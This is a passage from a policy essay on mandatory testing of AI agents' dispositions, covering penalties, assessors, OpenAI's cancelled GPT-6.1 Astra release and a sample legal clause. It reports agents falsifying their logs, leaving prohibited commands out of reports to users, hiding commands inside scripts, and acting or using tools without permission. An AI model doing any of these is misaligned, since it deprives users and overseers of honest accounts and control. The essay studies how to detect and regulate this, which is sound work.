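After a bad result, the developer should usually repair the agent and test it again. This deals with the danger and leaves the developer free to choose the method. Retraining may only teach the agent to pass the test, so the second test needs new scenarios, and the developer should have to report every version that failed. Officials can verify a change in the agent's permissions more easily than a change in its character.

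Restrictions allow a developer to learn from real use while few people depend on the model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI restricted access to one of its own models, which was trained for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited use by its staff revealed new kinds of failure, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. When a regulator imposes the restriction, customers may lose useful features because of something the model might never do to them. An expiry date would at least prevent the restriction from lasting longer than the reason for it.

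A regulator should almost never block a model because of a disposition alone. If the disposition is rare, most models that fail the test may be harmless, and blocking a model deprives everyone of it. Shevlane and colleagues pair disposition with capability, which suggests a better rule. A regulator should block a model only if it has both a bad disposition and the capability to do severe harm, and no milder restriction would be adequate.

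Some politicians think testing is too weak a response to the most capable systems. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. His ban would depend on what a system could do, so a good result on a dispositional test would presumably not exempt it.

### Why punishing bad results weakens the tests

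A developer that has to pay for bad test results has a reason to avoid finding them. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance its agent has a serious fault. If a test finds the fault, the law imposes a $20 million fine, and the company also loses $50 million in sales while it makes repairs.

| | Thorough test | Superficial test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the fault if it exists | 80% | 20% |
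| Expected fine | $4.8 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected loss from delay | $12 million | $3 million |
| Total | $16.8 million | $4.2 million |

The company expects to save $12.6 million by running a superficial test. Abolishing the fine would reduce that saving to $9 million, but wouldn't eliminate it, because any repair takes time. The threat of lawsuits gives the company a reason to test properly, though it may be too weak if victims are unlikely to discover what happened.

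The law therefore has to treat a superficial test as a failure to test. It can set a minimum number of runs, require scenarios the developer has not seen, and require a positive control to show that the grader catches misconduct. Anthropic's framework would penalise developers that skip required evaluations or make false statements about them, which is a good start.

One of Anthropic's options for blocking models would give developers an incentive to understate risk. A developer would commit a violation if its own risk assessment found that its deployed models posed a significant risk of catastrophe, so it could avoid the violation by writing a milder assessment. Anthropic partly solves this by also relying on the independent evaluator's conclusion.

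Penalties for concealment need to be large because many cases will go undetected. If hiding a bad result saves a company $50 million and there is a 25% chance of discovery, the penalty must exceed $200 million for concealment to lose money on average. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would barely affect the decision. Anthropic favors scaling penalties with a company's worldwide revenue. It also favors protecting employees who report violations, which makes discovery more likely.

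Aviation offers a model for protecting companies that report bad results. Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation explains in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that air-safety investigators try to find out what happened and prevent it from happening again, without assigning blame. American pilots can generally avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it to NASA within ten days. A testing law could similarly forbid fines for any result that a developer reports promptly and honestly. California's exclusion for deception that a test was designed to elicit may have a similar purpose, but it removes the duty to report as well as the risk of a penalty.

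This protection should not extend to claims by victims. A customer who loses data because of a known fault deserves compensation even if the developer told the regulator about the fault. Some developers will still hesitate to look for faults, but otherwise victims would have to bear the losses themselves.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its dispositions, although no law required it to. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further for later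 releases.

OpenAI's decision is good evidence for those who trust companies to act on their own. The company's tests found two faults that customers might have taken months to notice, and its managers gave up a product because of them. A law that required only capability tests would have added nothing, since neither fault concerned what the model could do.

But the decision was easier than it might be next time. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so its customers already had a strong model that behaved better. A company that had nothing comparable on sale, or that feared a rival was about to overtake it, might have released the model with a warning. OpenAI's rules would probably have allowed that. Its *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders reject the recommendations of its safety advisers, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

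A law with a limit on deceptive reports would have taken away part of that choice. It could also have required OpenAI to file the failure rates with an explanation, which might help other developers avoid the same training mistake. It would also have covered use by OpenAI's own staff, since cancelling a release does not by itself stop employees from using a model.

Jain's comparison with the previous model suggests another possible rule, that a new model must behave no worse than the one it replaces. Legislators would then not have to set a numerical limit. But a developer whose last model was dishonest could keep releasing dishonest ones, while a developer with an excellent record might fail because of a small chance difference. A fixed limit is fairer wherever testers can count the behaviour.

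### Objections to compulsory tests

Khan warns that much of what these proposals need does not exist. There is no accepted method for measuring loss of control and no established body of certified assessors. If Congress displaces state laws before the federal system works, there may be no effective rules for a time. Her warning is a strong objection to any law that makes developers prove a model will stay under control, but a weaker objection to a duty to count log edits, because a simple script can do that. Legislators could start with a few behaviours that a script can count and add others as the methods improve.

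Assessors are scarce, but few are needed. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. If five developers each needed three assessments of that size a year, the work would occupy 30 people full time. Finding 30 qualified people with no ties to the developers would be difficult, though far easier than staffing a bank regulator. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, so demand for assessors may grow quickly.

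A second objection is that the cost of testing will protect large companies from competition. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. The computing need not cost much. For an agent with a million sessions a day, 10,000 test runs of ordinary length add about 1% to one day's use. Lawyers and outside assessors cost more, and a large company can spread that expense over more customers. Governments could reduce the disadvantage by providing free test software and paying part of smaller firms' assessor fees.

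Assessors may also go easy on the companies that pay them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would choose its own verifier. King expects verifiers to protect their reputations and licences. But he also says no developer wants a verifier known for being slow or expensive, and a thorough verifier may be both. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, with the industry paying into a common fund.

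OpenAI's agreements with assessors show how much an assessor can depend on a developer, even when both mean well. According to thezvi, Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argue that the terms let the company hide what it wants. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. A law could give assessors a right to the information they need, so they would not have to negotiate for it.

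Finally, a pass may give false comfort. OpenAI's model for long tasks had been through the company's usual tests before staff discovered its new failures. The law can limit this danger by making a result expire when the agent changes and by forbidding developers to advertise a pass as proof of safety. Anthropic and Amodei both say that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Developers would then still have a reason to look for dangers that the official test leaves out.

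### A sample clause

The following clause applies these choices to one behaviour. It covers the agent's reports to its users as well as its log, because locking the log doesn't make those reports honest.

> (1) This section applies to any developer whose autonomous agent runs, or is likely to run, more than 100,000 sessions a day for customers or in the developer's own business. (2) The developer must test the agent before its staff use it in their work, before release, and after any change that could affect the result. (3) The test must measure how often the agent disobeys its instructions by making its log or its reports to users false or incomplete. The developer must set the number of runs in advance, at 3,000 or more. An independent assessor must choose a third of the scenarios and keep them secret until the test. (4) The developer must keep a full record of every run. Within 14 days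 it must send the regulator the results for each version, including failed attempts to falsify a record. (5) Unless the test shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer must investigate the cause, reduce the risk and test again before using or releasing the agent. (6) If the developer does not meet this limit, the regulator may restrict what the agent can do. It may block the agent only if it proves that false records could lead to severe harm that no restriction would prevent. Any order lapses after 90 days unless the regulator justifies it again. (7) The regulator may fine a developer for failing to test, for concealing or misreporting a result, or for using or releasing an agent in breach of this section, but not for a result that the developer reported honestly and on time. (8) Compliance with this section is not a defence to a claim by an injured person.

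For the company with the log-editing agent, each paragraph would work as follows:

1. The company expects a million sessions a day, so the law applies to it even though it spends too little on research to count as a frontier developer.
2. Its tests before release are on time. If its engineers have already begun to use the agent in their work, however, the company has broken the law.
3. The original 200 runs are too few, and the company chose every scenario itself. In a new test of 3,000 runs, the agent would need a perfect score, and even an agent that falsifies a record only once in 3,000 runs would have just a 37% chance of achieving one. With 10,000 runs, the company can pass with up to four failures, and the same agent would pass about 76% of the time. The company sensibly chooses 10,000.
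4. It sends the regulator the three edits from the first test, with the conditions in which they occurred and the two flags that its evaluators rejected.
5. All three edits followed a command that the agent's instructions prohibited. The company moves the log to a computer the agent cannot reach and runs the new test. The agent tries to edit the log in 90 runs and fails each time, but in 12 runs it leaves a prohibited command out of its report to the user. Twelve is too many. The company adds ordinary software that lists every such command at the end of the report, and tests again with new scenarios. This time two reports are incomplete, because the agent had hidden the command inside a script. The agent passes, and the company reports both tests along with the failed attempts.
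6. The regulator has no ground for an order. Had the company refused to change anything, the regulator could have barred the agent from writing to its log. It could not have blocked the release without proof that the false records might cause severe harm.
7. Nobody fines the company for the three edits or the 12 incomplete reports. If its managers had sent in only the final test, the regulator could have fined them for concealing the others.
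8. Six months later, the agent deletes a customer's files and leaves this out of its report. The customer sues. The company can use its tests to show that it took care, and the customer can use them to show that it knew the agent sometimes hid what it had done.
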